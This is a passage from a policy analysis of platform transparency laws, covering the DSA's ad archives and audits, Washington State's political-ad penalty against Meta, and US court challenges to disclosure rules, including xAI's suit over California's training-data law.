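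The Commission has pursued Meta on other grounds. It accepted Meta's commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Its preliminary findings of December 2026 on scam ads do not concern the Ad Library. The Commission said that millions of deceptive ads had been shown billions of times in the EU. Meta was legally required to archive its ads for most of this period, so a public record did not by itself keep scams at a tolerable level.

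### What the legal duty improved

Many more companies now have an archive, which is the clearest gain. In Mozilla's test, LinkedIn's records began in June 2023, Booking.com's in August 2023 and TikTok's in October 2023, all close to when the duty took effect, which suggests that the law caused the increase. Facebook and Google already had archives, but they had not included targeting data when disclosing it was voluntary.

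The law also made outsiders' complaints harder to ignore. When Facebook refused to repair a fault in its API in 2019, Mozilla could do little except publicise the refusal. X similarly ignored CheckFirst in 2023, but the Commission interviewed CheckFirst, repeated the tests and used the results as evidence for a fine.

Even so, X kept a defective archive for more than two years at a cost of €35 million. TikTok's case suggests that a company willing to negotiate can agree to specific improvements without being fined. Two cases are too few to show which approach works better, particularly as X hasn't finished its repairs and its appeal is still pending.

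Legal requirements have done less to make the archives comparable or their contents reliable. Each company still uses its own format, so researchers following one advertiser across several platforms must learn a different system for each. CheckFirst has proposed a common format, but companies don't have to adopt it. The Commission can compel a platform to name who paid for an ad, but none of the tests described here compared those names with payment records. Archives of political ads also depend on platforms continuing to carry such ads, which Meta stopped doing in the EU in 2025.

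Researchers' access under Article 40 has similar gaps. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) compared the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed automated accounts around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections with those the companies' research tools returned. Meta's tool excluded accounts with too few followers, which removed 49% of the Instagram posts the test accounts had seen. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political content.

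X's plan could leave researchers with the same problem, because X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much that is. Bekavac and Palmieri want X's auditor to compare the data researchers receive with what users see. An auditor who checked only that X had an application form and had waived its fees could approve a system that omitted half the posts.

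## Fines, court challenges and withdrawal under disclosure laws

X has appealed its European fine and promised to fix the problems. Companies can also challenge American disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, or stop selling whatever the law covers. Meta has tried both in Washington State, but the courts have still ordered it to pay $35 million.

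### Washington State's right to ask for ad records

Washington State's 1972 campaign finance law lets the public inspect the records of businesses that sell political advertising. In 2018 the state's regulator specified what digital platforms must record for each political ad, including who paid, the exact cost, the audience targeted and reached, and how many times people saw the ad. Platforms must keep these records for five years. They can either publish them online or answer requests from anyone within two business days.

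Meta's Ad Library contained much of the information required by Washington's disclosure law, but it left out the sponsor's street address, the payment details and exact cost, the targeted audience and the exact number of views, according to the Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Meta therefore still had to answer requests for information. In December 2018 it received a $200,000 penalty for failing to answer two requests fully, and soon afterwards it banned ads about "candidates, elections or ballot initiatives" in the state.

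Between 2019 and 2021, three people sent Meta 12 requests for records of political ads, and Meta does not dispute that its responses broke the law. At least 254 of the ads they asked about dated from 2019, after the ban on such ads. Meta argued on appeal that "some users chose to ignore the ban and ran those ads anyway", according to MediaPost's *Court Upholds Meta's $25 Million Fine Over Political Ad Disclosures*. Meta still had to keep records after the ban, and enforcing the ban depended on finding undeclared political ads, which Facebook did badly in every audit described earlier.

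The right to request records lets anyone run a small audit. A voter who asks about an ad she saw knows within two days whether the platform has answered, and she needs no special access to its systems. But if the platform provides a longer list of ads, she can't easily tell whether it omits ones she never saw.

### How 12 requests became 822 violations

The law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which a court can triple if the violation was intentional. In 2022 the trial judge imposed the maximum and tripled it. He counted the violations by ad:

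- Two people's requests in 2019 covered 254 ads.
- One of them asked again in 2021, about another 157 ads.
- The third person asked for every political ad shown in the state since 2016. This included the same 411 ads, so the judge counted them a second time.
- Penalty = 822 violations × $10,000 × 3 = $24.66 million

The third person's request covered at least 1,600 ads. If the judge had counted them all, he would have found at least 2,011 violations and could have set the penalty at $60.3 million.

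Meta argued that it had committed one violation per request. Three of the nine state Supreme Court justices proposed a middle position, counting each ad once no matter how many people had asked about it.

| Way of counting | Violations | Penalty at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each request | 12 | $360,000 |
| Each ad, once | 411 | $12.33 million |
| Each ad, again for a further requester | 822 | $24.66 million |

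Meta's method would have made the fine for hiding 1,000 ads the same as for hiding one, provided that somebody asked for them all in a single request. The trial judge's method could instead punish a platform too heavily. If ten friends requested the same list, a platform that ignored them could owe ten times as much, although the public would have lost no more information. However, judges can set a lower amount after weighing factors such as good faith and the offender's resources.

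The judge also awarded the state triple its legal costs, which brought the total to $35.2 million. The penalty accrues interest at 12% a year, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, or almost $3 million. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission, the state's regulator, believes it is the largest campaign finance penalty in US history (*Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook*, 2026). Based on its 2024 revenue, Meta takes in as much as the whole judgment in less than two hours.

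Compliance might have been far cheaper. An expert for the state estimated that adding a Washington section to the Ad Library would cost about $200,000. Meta's expert replied that the company would also have to identify every political ad, which would require ongoing human review. That objection has some merit, because Facebook's software missed many undeclared ads. But Meta never estimated the cost, even after two years of gathering evidence, and it conceded in court that it could comply. The trial judge concluded that Meta refused only because "they don't want to let the public see how the sausage is made".

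### A divided court and a petition to Washington, DC

Meta lost its first appeal in December 2024. On June 18, 2026, the state Supreme Court ruled six to three that Meta had broken a valid law. The three dissenters wanted a trial on how heavily the law burdened Meta.

The penalty stood even though only three of the nine justices supported it. Three others would have counted each ad only once, and the three dissenters considered the total unconstitutionally excessive, but neither objection had a majority. Another court could easily count the ads differently.

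Meta had suggested several less strict rules, including one requiring platforms to disclose only the ads that buyers declared political. The three justices who wrote the lead opinion objected that mislabelled ads would go unreported. They also saw a benefit in making platforms disclose facts that campaigns already report, because the public can compare the two records.

On November 13, 2026, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. Meta argued in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Clement, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) that the law makes it "financially irrational" to carry political ads and that the public hardly uses it, since only three people made requests between 2018 and 2021. The state court had already answered the second point by saying that one journalist or academic can make a request and pass the information on to many readers. The petition was still pending in early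 December.

### Which facts a state can demand

An American court reviewing a disclosure law first decides what kind of speech the law compels, because that determines how strong the state's justification must be.

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential review | Plain, uncontroversial facts about a product or service | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, without undue burden |
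| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | A substantial aim that the law directly advances |
| Exacting scrutiny | Election disclosures | An important aim and a law closely fitted to it |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech on subjects the state has chosen | A compelling aim that no less restrictive law would serve |

A law that requires a bakery to list its ingredients compels it to state facts about something it sells. If the law also required the bakery to explain what it considers an unhealthy diet, it would compel an opinion, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, a test that states rarely pass.

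It is unclear which standard of review applies to laws requiring political ad records. In the Washington case, the lead opinion applied exacting scrutiny. Three other justices preferred deferential review, reasoning that Meta was only describing a commercial service and that the law exposed nobody's membership of a political group. Both groups upheld the law, so the choice of standard did not affect Meta's liability.

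### Maryland's ad law and the newspapers

Meta relies mainly on *Washington Post v. McManus*, a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Maryland had required websites, including newspapers' sites, to disclose who bought political ads and for how much. The court ruled for the newspapers that sued, finding that the law failed even exacting scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny.

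Part of its reasoning was that candidates and websites have different incentives. A candidate wants to win, so she will probably keep advertising even if she has to disclose who paid. A website carries the ads only for revenue, so it will stop if disclosure costs more than they bring in. A disclosure law that applies to websites can therefore reduce political speech without banning any.

The Washington justices accepted that a platform might respond in this way, but the lead opinion held that the Constitution doesn't protect Meta from its own business decisions. It also distinguished the Maryland case, because the Fourth Circuit had limited its ruling to news outlets and declined to discuss social media. The two rulings conflict less directly than Meta suggests in its petition. But the incentive argument applies to any company that carries other people's ads, and the US Supreme Court could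 extend it.

### California's content moderation reports

In 2022 California passed a law, AB 587, that required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the state twice a year on how they moderate content. The reports had to cover hate speech or racism, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and later drug distribution. A company had to give its definition of each category, if it had one, along with its policies and the number of posts it had flagged and acted on.

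X sued in 2023. The trial court saw the reports as factual and refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision in September 2024. Judge Smith (2024) wrote for the appeals court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but that its views on what counts as hate speech or misinformation are not. The reports did not advertise anything or propose a sale, and X had no economic reason to write them. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could survive it.

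California had pointed out that a company without a definition of hate speech could simply report that it had none. Smith replied that even that report would reveal a position on a contested subject and attract criticism. The ruling against the definitions also applied to the figures because the law sorted them into the same categories, so a company reporting that it had removed 12,000 racist posts would first have to decide which posts were racist.

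The court did not rule on less contentious parts of the report, such as how a company responds to users' complaints or when a human reviews a decision made by software. X had not appealed over the duty to post its terms of service. Smith also suggested two narrower alternatives, without promising they would be lawful. A state could ask whether a company moderates a category without asking it to define the category, or ask for a sample of removed posts without an explanation. Outsiders would arguably learn more from a sample than from the company's own totals, because they could judge the posts themselves.

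California settled with X in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the blocked provisions. Legislators who want comparable figures need platforms to use the same categories, but California's law faced strict scrutiny because it chose controversial ones. Laws in Texas and Florida had required platforms to disclose moderation standards or overall statistics without naming such categories, and other appeals courts had reviewed those disclosure rules more leniently.

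### Emissions figures and climate forecasts

The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on November 9, 2026, in a case about two California climate laws. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce had sued to block both laws and partly won, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges accepted that investors need accurate emissions data. They rejected California's separate claim that the law would prevent misleading speech, because the state had not shown that companies that talked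 about climate change routinely misled people.

Two other requirements failed strict scrutiny. One covered emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties, which companies would often have had to estimate from industry averages. The other required a report every two years on the financial risks a company faces from climate change. The judges considered these reports subjective because a company would have to predict laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how to respond.

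The decision is preliminary, and both sides can present more evidence. The trial court must still decide whether the rule on a company's own emissions can stand without the rule on third parties. If it can't, California will probably lose both rules.

### xAI's challenge to training data summaries

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the same question to AI. California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system that they offer to the public in California, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. An illustrator could use a summary to learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so she may still be unable to find out whether it contains her drawings, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force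 AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It makes three constitutional arguments:

- California is compelling the company to speak, and is discriminating against its viewpoint.
- Publishing trade secrets would destroy their value, which amounts to taking the company's property. xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)).
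- The law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and applied intermediate scrutiny to the free speech claim. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

Much of the appeal concerns why consumers need the information. In its opening brief, xAI said California had offered only "consumer curiosity" as a reason. It said the judge had acknowledged this was not enough but had speculated that the state might later prove something better (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). California answered that the facts help people choose between competing AI models, which makes the summaries "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California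 AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The bill's author had given the same reason before it passed, saying consumers could use the information to "compare competing systems and services" (quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). This helps California because it shows the state did not invent the purpose after xAI sued.

The Ninth Circuit's earlier rulings seem to favour California on the type of speech. A training data summary describes what a developer has already done, much as an emissions report describes what a factory has emitted. It doesn't require the developer to define misinformation or predict the future. xAI has a stronger argument on the state's purpose. Investors use emissions figures to price a company's shares, but California may find it harder to show that ordinary users choose a chatbot based on its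 training data.

A vague summary gives competitors little information and consumers little to compare. If California required enough detail to make the summaries useful, it would strengthen xAI's trade secret argument that the law gives rivals a "roadmap".

California also has outside support. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes a brief arguing that large AI developers control nearly all the information about how their systems work. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology wrote another brief supporting the state, joined by a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups (S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026)). Ben Rashkovich, senior counsel at Legal Advocates, expects California to win, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, according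 to the same article. California and the coalition want deferential review, because even intermediate scrutiny would give developers a stronger basis for suing and could delay other laws.

On November 18, 2026, xAI again asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the March decision. The court had published no ruling by November 28, so AB 2013 remained in force.

### Drafting choices that have survived

The cases are at different stages, and those over Washington's ad records, California's climate laws and AI training data are still open.

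| Law | Disclosures that courts have let stand | Disclosures that courts have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, political ads | Cost, targeting and reach of each ad | None |
| Maryland, political ads | None for the newspapers that sued | Buyers and prices |
| California, content moderation | Terms of service | Definitions and figures for contested categories |
| California, climate | A company's own emissions | Third parties' emissions and forecasts of climate risk |
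| California, AI training data | High-level summaries | None |

States have had the most success in court when they asked a company for specific facts about its own past conduct. It also helped Washington that Meta already collected the information in the normal course of business. Legislators can further strengthen a law by recording, before anyone sues, who will use the information and for what decision. California's climate and AI cases both depended partly on that question.

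For AI, this favours rules that require developers to report what has happened. Reporting how many times agents left their test environment this year is like reporting a factory's emissions, whereas estimating how likely the next model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to the climate forecasts that the Ninth Circuit blocked. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide both incident reports and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so a court could treat the two requirements differently. But a developer would struggle to argue that its risk assessment was only an opinion if it had already run the tests and published the conclusions to attract customers.

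### Withdrawal from political advertising

Google has repeatedly stopped selling political ads where disclosure laws applied. Canada's 2018 election law required large platforms to keep a public register of political ads. In March 2019 Google announced that it would not accept such ads for that year's federal election, saying its automated auctions made the register too hard to maintain. Facebook kept selling political ads and built a register, which weakens Google's case that the law was unworkable, although the two companies sell ads differently. Google has also stopped selling political ads in Washington State, as Clement and colleagues pointed out in Meta's petition.

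The EU's political advertising regulation led Google and Meta to leave the EU political ad market, which is much larger. Since October 10, 2025, it has required political ads to carry a label and a notice of who paid, how much, which election the ad concerns and how the advertiser targeted it. It also restricts targeting based on personal data. Google announced its exit in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both complained that the rules were unworkable or legally uncertain. Because the regulation combined disclosure with limits on targeting, the exits don't show that disclosure alone caused them.

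In each case, much of the harm fell on honest advertisers. As the Washington Supreme Court acknowledged, candidates with little money rely on cheap targeted ads, and those who obey a ban lose them. Other advertisers ignore bans. The Hungarian and Dutch ads described earlier ran after Meta banned political ads in the EU, and the Washington ads ran after its ban there. A platform that no longer accepts political ads also has no declared ones to archive, so the public record includes only those the platform catches.

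Older records can also disappear. In September 2025, researchers reported that they could no longer find past EU political ads in Google's public archive. The Digital Services Act's one-year limit would have let platforms delete the last of these records by October 2026 anyway. Washington State's five-year rule covers past ads even after a platform leaves the market.

### Whether a frontier developer could leave as cheaply

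Political ads make up a small share of a large platform's revenue. The 2020 audit by Edelson's team covered about a year and $625 million of US ads, equal to about 1% of Facebook's worldwide 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. Facebook could stop selling such ads and keep all its users and other advertisers.

A frontier developer has no equivalent product line to drop. AB 2013 covers any generative AI system a developer offers to the public in California, so xAI could avoid the law only by withdrawing its chatbot, Grok, from the state and losing its customers there to competitors willing to publish a summary. It went to court instead. Meta faced a similar choice in Taiwan, where the threatened fines exceeded its entire local profit, but it verified advertisers rather than leave.

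Partial withdrawal would cost less than full withdrawal. A developer could delay one model or feature in a state with strict rules while continuing to sell its older models there. It could also avoid disclosure under AB 2013 by using a new model only inside the company, for work such as research or programming, because the law applies only to systems that the public can use. Outsiders would then know less about the developer's most advanced system than about its older ones.

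Legislators can make this kind of exit harder by choosing a different trigger. California's emissions law applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so a company can't escape it by dropping a single product. An AI law with a similar trigger could cover internal models as well as public ones, and a developer would have to stop doing business in California to avoid it.

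## Platform transparency reports and the firms paid to check them

Someone who has seen an ad can look for it in an ad archive, but a transparency report contains mostly totals, such as the number of complaints received or posts removed. Readers have no individual items to look up, so they have to trust the company's count and its rule for what to count. Meta and the European Union have both turned to outside auditors to make such totals more credible. In both cases, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

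### How Facebook undercounted complaints in Germany

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social networks to remove hate speech and incitement to violence within 24 hours or face fines of up to €50 million, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019). From January 2018, Facebook also had to report twice a year on how it had dealt with complaints about illegal content, according to Drabiniok's *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* (2019).

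Facebook's report for the first half of 2018 counted fewer than 2,000 complaints, while YouTube and Twitter each counted more than 200,000. Much of the gap came from how the platforms collected and counted complaints. YouTube and Twitter had added a NetzDG option to their existing menus for flagging posts. Facebook had both an ordinary "report" button and a special NetzDG form, but counted only complaints made through the form, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019).

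An invented example shows how much a counting rule can matter:

| Complaints about illegal posts | Received | Led to removal | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the special form | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Through the ordinary button | 99,000 | 49,500 | 50% |
| Total | 100,000 | 49,800 | 49.8% |

This network could truthfully report that it had received 1,000 complaints through its NetzDG form and removed 30% of the posts. Under the rule, its figures would cover only those 1,000 complaints instead of 100,000. A reader who compared it with its competitors might conclude that it had very little hate speech, when in fact few people had used the form.

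In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million under the country's hate speech law because the company's transparency report did not reflect the actual number of complaints. The office also found that the report gave incomplete information about the language skills of the staff who handled complaints, according to *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019). Facebook disputed the finding, said the law was unclear and announced an appeal "to get the clarity we need", but said it intended to drop the appeal later, the Associated Press (2019) reported.

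### A public record for each moderation decision

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders individual records to compare with a platform's totals. When a platform removes or restricts a post or account, it must send the user a "statement of reasons" and send a copy, without personal data, to the Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. A record might show that a platform removed a video for nudity one day after it was posted, and that software found the video but a human decided to remove it.

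Researchers can count these records and compare them with the platform's transparency reports. But they can't look up individual posts, as Mozilla looked up individual ads, because the records don't identify the posts. They can establish that the platform's records and reports disagree, but often not which is wrong.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, made the first systematic comparison. They analysed all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. X's two accounts of its moderation in late 2023 differed the most:

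| | X's transparency report | X's database records |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 54 days | 100 days |
| Actions | About 2.05 million | 466,400 |
| Actions per day | About 38,000 | About 4,700 |
| Share using automation | 36.5% for content, 74.3% for accounts | 0% |
| Main subject | Spam accounts | AI-generated or similar synthetic media (99.8%) |

The periods overlap only partly, but that can't plausibly explain an eightfold difference in daily actions. X also reported in its records that it had acted on every item on the day it appeared, without any help from software. Trujillo and colleagues considered this very implausible.

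Other platforms had smaller problems. Facebook reported that it had removed 46.7 million pieces of content automatically, yet it marked none of its database records as fully automated. Automated removals made up 45% of the total in TikTok's report but 95% in the database. Snapchat recorded hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers", expert bodies that national authorities appoint under the DSA, before any authority had appointed one. Snapchat had its own programme with the same name, so this was probably an honest mistake.

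*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined how informative the records were, using a sample of 131 million from ten days in November 2023. The sample included shops and app stores as well as social media. Platforms cited a breach of their own terms in 99.8% of cases and illegality in only 0.2%, so the database reveals little about illegal content.

Platforms must also describe the facts behind each decision. Google Shopping, which submitted more than half the records, used the same paragraph in 99.5% of them. TikTok used one sentence in 98.5% of its records, saying only that it had made the decision after investigating on its own initiative. A user whose video was removed could not learn from this what she had done wrong. The Commission is partly to blame because it made many of the more informative fields optional.

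### What standard forms did and did not fix

From July 1, 2025, the Commission required platforms to use standard, machine-readable templates for their transparency reports. It also adjusted the database's categories to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested the first reports in this format against 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. The same eight platforms all still had inconsistencies.

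The table compares the two sources' figures for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their own rules. The figures should roughly match.

| Platform | Actions in its report | Records in the database | Records as a share of reported actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million | 107% |
| YouTube, ads | 48.3 million | 49.0 million | 102% |
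| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million | 95% |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million | 91% |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million | 65% |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million | 4% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million | 3% |
| YouTube, users' content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million | 0.6% |
| X | 20.9 million | None | 0% |

YouTube's two rows suggest that the company can make the numbers match, since it did so for ads. For complaints about illegal content, the mismatch sometimes went the other way. Snapchat listed 2,961 actions following such complaints in its report but sent the database about 1.76 million records of them, almost 600 times as many. As in Germany in 2018, someone who read only the report would have had no reason to suspect that another count existed.

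Some figures were odd even without a comparison. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google, its parent company, blamed limits on tracking one person across several devices, but the figure covered signed-in users. YouTube also reported that its moderation software had a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for ads. Taken literally, the software found almost every bad ad and missed more than 99.8% of bad videos and comments. It seems more likely that YouTube calculated the two figures differently, but there was no way to tell from the template.

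X sent almost no records for the first eight weeks of the period, and its later ones arrived a median of 31 days after the decision. In nearly all of them, X reported acting on synthetic media the same day and without automation, as it had two years earlier. X's transparency report, however, was among the more detailed and consistent, so Trujillo and colleagues suspected that separate teams prepared the records and the report.

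The researchers caution that a mismatch does not prove that a platform misreported anything, since it may have used different counting rules or dates.

### Facebook's prevalence measure

Most moderation statistics describe what a platform caught. Facebook reported that it acted on 17.4 million items for hate speech in the last quarter of 2021 and found 95.9% of them before any user complained. It calls this percentage its "proactive rate".

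Suppose a platform carries 1,000 hateful posts. Its software finds 96, users report another 4, and nobody catches the other 900. The proactive rate is 96%, although 90% of the hateful posts are still there.

Facebook's "prevalence" measure avoids this problem by including violations that the company missed. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) sets out the method. Meta draws a sample of the occasions on which someone viewed a piece of content. At least two reviewers judge whether each sampled item broke the rules, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta then estimates:

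- Prevalence = views of violating content ÷ views of all content

Facebook estimated the prevalence of hate speech at 0.02% to 0.03% of views, or two to three in every 10,000. Prevalence is a better measure of what users encounter than the proactive rate, because the sample can include posts that nobody caught.

Meta writes the rules and trains the reviewers, so its prevalence figures count content as harmless when Meta wrongly considers it acceptable. The samples behind these figures cover parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not every language. Meta published no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation.

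A worldwide average can also hide a local crisis. Imagine that one country accounts for 1% of all views and that 1% of the views there are of hate speech. Everywhere else, the rate is 0.02%:

- Worldwide prevalence = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × 0.02%) = 0.03%

People in that country see hate speech 50 times as often as people elsewhere, but the worldwide figure is still within the range Facebook published. Separate figures for each country and language would show the difference.

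### The popularity report that Facebook shelved

In August 2021 Facebook published a report on the most widely viewed content on its US service from April to June. Recipes, cute animals and similar content dominated the list. Two days later, the New York Times revealed that Facebook had also prepared a report for January to March but had not released it. Qatar Tribune reprinted the story as *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*.

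The most viewed link in the unpublished report was a news article suggesting that a COVID-19 vaccine might have caused a Florida doctor's death. The link had nearly 54 million views, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Releases Shelved Transparency Report*. Anchorage Daily News' *Facebook says post that cast doubt on coronavirus vaccine* (2021) noted that there was not enough evidence to say whether the vaccine had played any part.

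Internal emails showed that executives had held the report back because they feared it would make the company look bad. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone gave a different reason: "there were key fixes to the system we wanted to make". Both reasons could be true, but Facebook released the report the day after the Times story, so any remaining faults were not serious enough to prevent publication.

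An auditor could have found every number in the April to June report correct. But Facebook had seen the results for both quarters before deciding which to publish, and readers of the published report had no way of knowing that a less flattering one existed. A law that fixes the reporting dates in advance, as Germany's did, removes the choice of which quarter to publish.

### What EY checked for Meta

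Facebook promised an outside audit of its quarterly enforcement figures, including prevalence, in August 2020 (Sarang, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, 2020). It invited bids and selected the accounting firm EY. According to the timeline in Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), EY tested the figures from October 2021 to March 2022. Meta published the result in May 2022, 21 months after its promise.

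EY concluded that Meta had calculated its figures for the last quarter of 2021 according to its stated criteria, and that its internal controls were suitably designed. In Sarang, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Meta accurately reported that EY had found the calculations "fairly stated". EY's opinion also lists what it left out:

| Question about a hate speech figure | Covered by EY's opinion? |
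|---|---|
| Did Meta follow its own formula? | Yes |
| Were Meta's controls designed to catch errors in the calculation? | Yes |
| Did Meta's reviewers correctly judge which posts broke its rules? | No |
| Are Meta's rules on hate speech adequate? | No |

Suppose Meta samples 10,000 views and its reviewers judge that three were of hate speech, a prevalence of 0.03%. An auditor can confirm that Meta drew the sample properly, recorded the judgments and calculated the rate correctly. The auditor's opinion would be the same even if experts in the local language would have recognised 12 of the views as hate speech, making the true rate in the sample 0.12%.

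Such checks are still useful. The error described earlier, which left half of US users out of Facebook's data for researchers, went unnoticed for about two years. Meta (2022) said it computed each enforcement figure at least twice, using separate software, to catch mistakes in adding up the data. EY's work gave outsiders some assurance that such controls existed. But it covered only one quarter's figures, and an auditor with the same brief could have approved Facebook's German complaint total, which was correct if the stated criterion was "complaints received through the NetzDG form".

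### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they meet a wide range of legal duties, including those on transparency reports, content moderation and risk assessments. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the rules meant to keep auditors independent. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

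The first audit reports, on 19 services, appeared in late 2024. EY audited about half of the services, including Facebook and Instagram, whose enforcement figures it had assessed in 2022. Deloitte and KPMG audited most of the others.

The auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted 18 of the 19 first reports as negative, but that count includes qualified opinions, which auditors can give for less serious problems. Zornetta's tables show outright failures at nine services. Either count suggests that auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them.

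In the second round, in 2025, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. All three work for KPMG. They also report that the share of individual conclusions that were negative fell from 11% to 6%. These results fit together because each service has so many duties. If a platform has 60 duties and a 6% chance of failing each, then:

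- Chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.94^60 = 98%

Real failures are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows why an overall "negative" is a poor measure of how well a platform behaves. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative.

Access to internal records let auditors find errors that outsiders could not have. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its transparency report. Booking.com had misreported how many government orders it received about illegal products. LinkedIn had not documented the steps it took to produce its figures, so its auditor could not reach a conclusion about them.

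Auditors also missed problems that were visible in public data. FTI Consulting, which audited X, found that X had met its duty to submit records to the Transparency Database. X's own transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, but the database contained no X records marked as automated. FTI found nine failures at X, more than auditors found at any other service except Booking.com, so it was not lenient throughout. Zornetta suggests that FTI checked whether X had submitted records, but not whether they were complete or accurate. Few auditors systematically compared transparency reports with the database, although doing so requires no special access.

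Auditors also gave no opinion on many duties that the Commission was already investigating, as KPMG reported. There were 14 such duties each at Facebook and Instagram and 19 at AliExpress, so readers learned little from the audits about some of the areas where regulators suspected problems. The law allows auditors to withhold an opinion if they explain why, but *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) lists "illegitimate audit gaps" among the main weaknesses of the first round.

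On risks to society, such as threats to elections, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). A platform could pass such a check with a thorough document that underestimated the risk. Only X received a negative opinion on its duties concerning these risks.

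### Who sets the standard

The Commission did not define what counts as compliance with many of the duties, so platforms proposed their own benchmarks. Claire Pershan of Mozilla had warned in 2023 that companies would supply the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". For example, the law requires platforms to send records to the database "without undue delay", which YouTube interpreted as within four days. Its auditor found that 14% of YouTube's records had missed that deadline. If YouTube had chosen 30 days instead, it might have passed without sending any records sooner.

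Large audit firms had raised a similar objection before the rules became final. They told the Commission that if auditors had to define the criteria themselves, the results would be hard to compare and the auditors' independence could suffer. At least one commenter also wanted a lower standard of proof, under which an auditor would state only that it had found no evidence of serious error. Such audits would be easier to complete, but readers would learn less from a clean result.

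Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* was more positive, calling the first reports and risk assessments the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. These documents revealed faults that the companies had not previously disclosed. Negative conclusions fell in the second round, possibly because platforms corrected some of those faults, but easier benchmarks or a different mix of services could also explain the fall.

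Zornetta wants common audit criteria and routine comparison of transparency reports with the database. Trujillo and colleagues propose that software check each report against the official template before publication, which would catch many formatting errors. Only the comparison with the database would catch contradictions such as X's, and a platform that omitted the same decisions from both the report and the database would still pass. To find those omissions, an auditor would have to count the decisions independently, starting from the platform's internal moderation logs, as Zalando's auditor started from the company's internal data.

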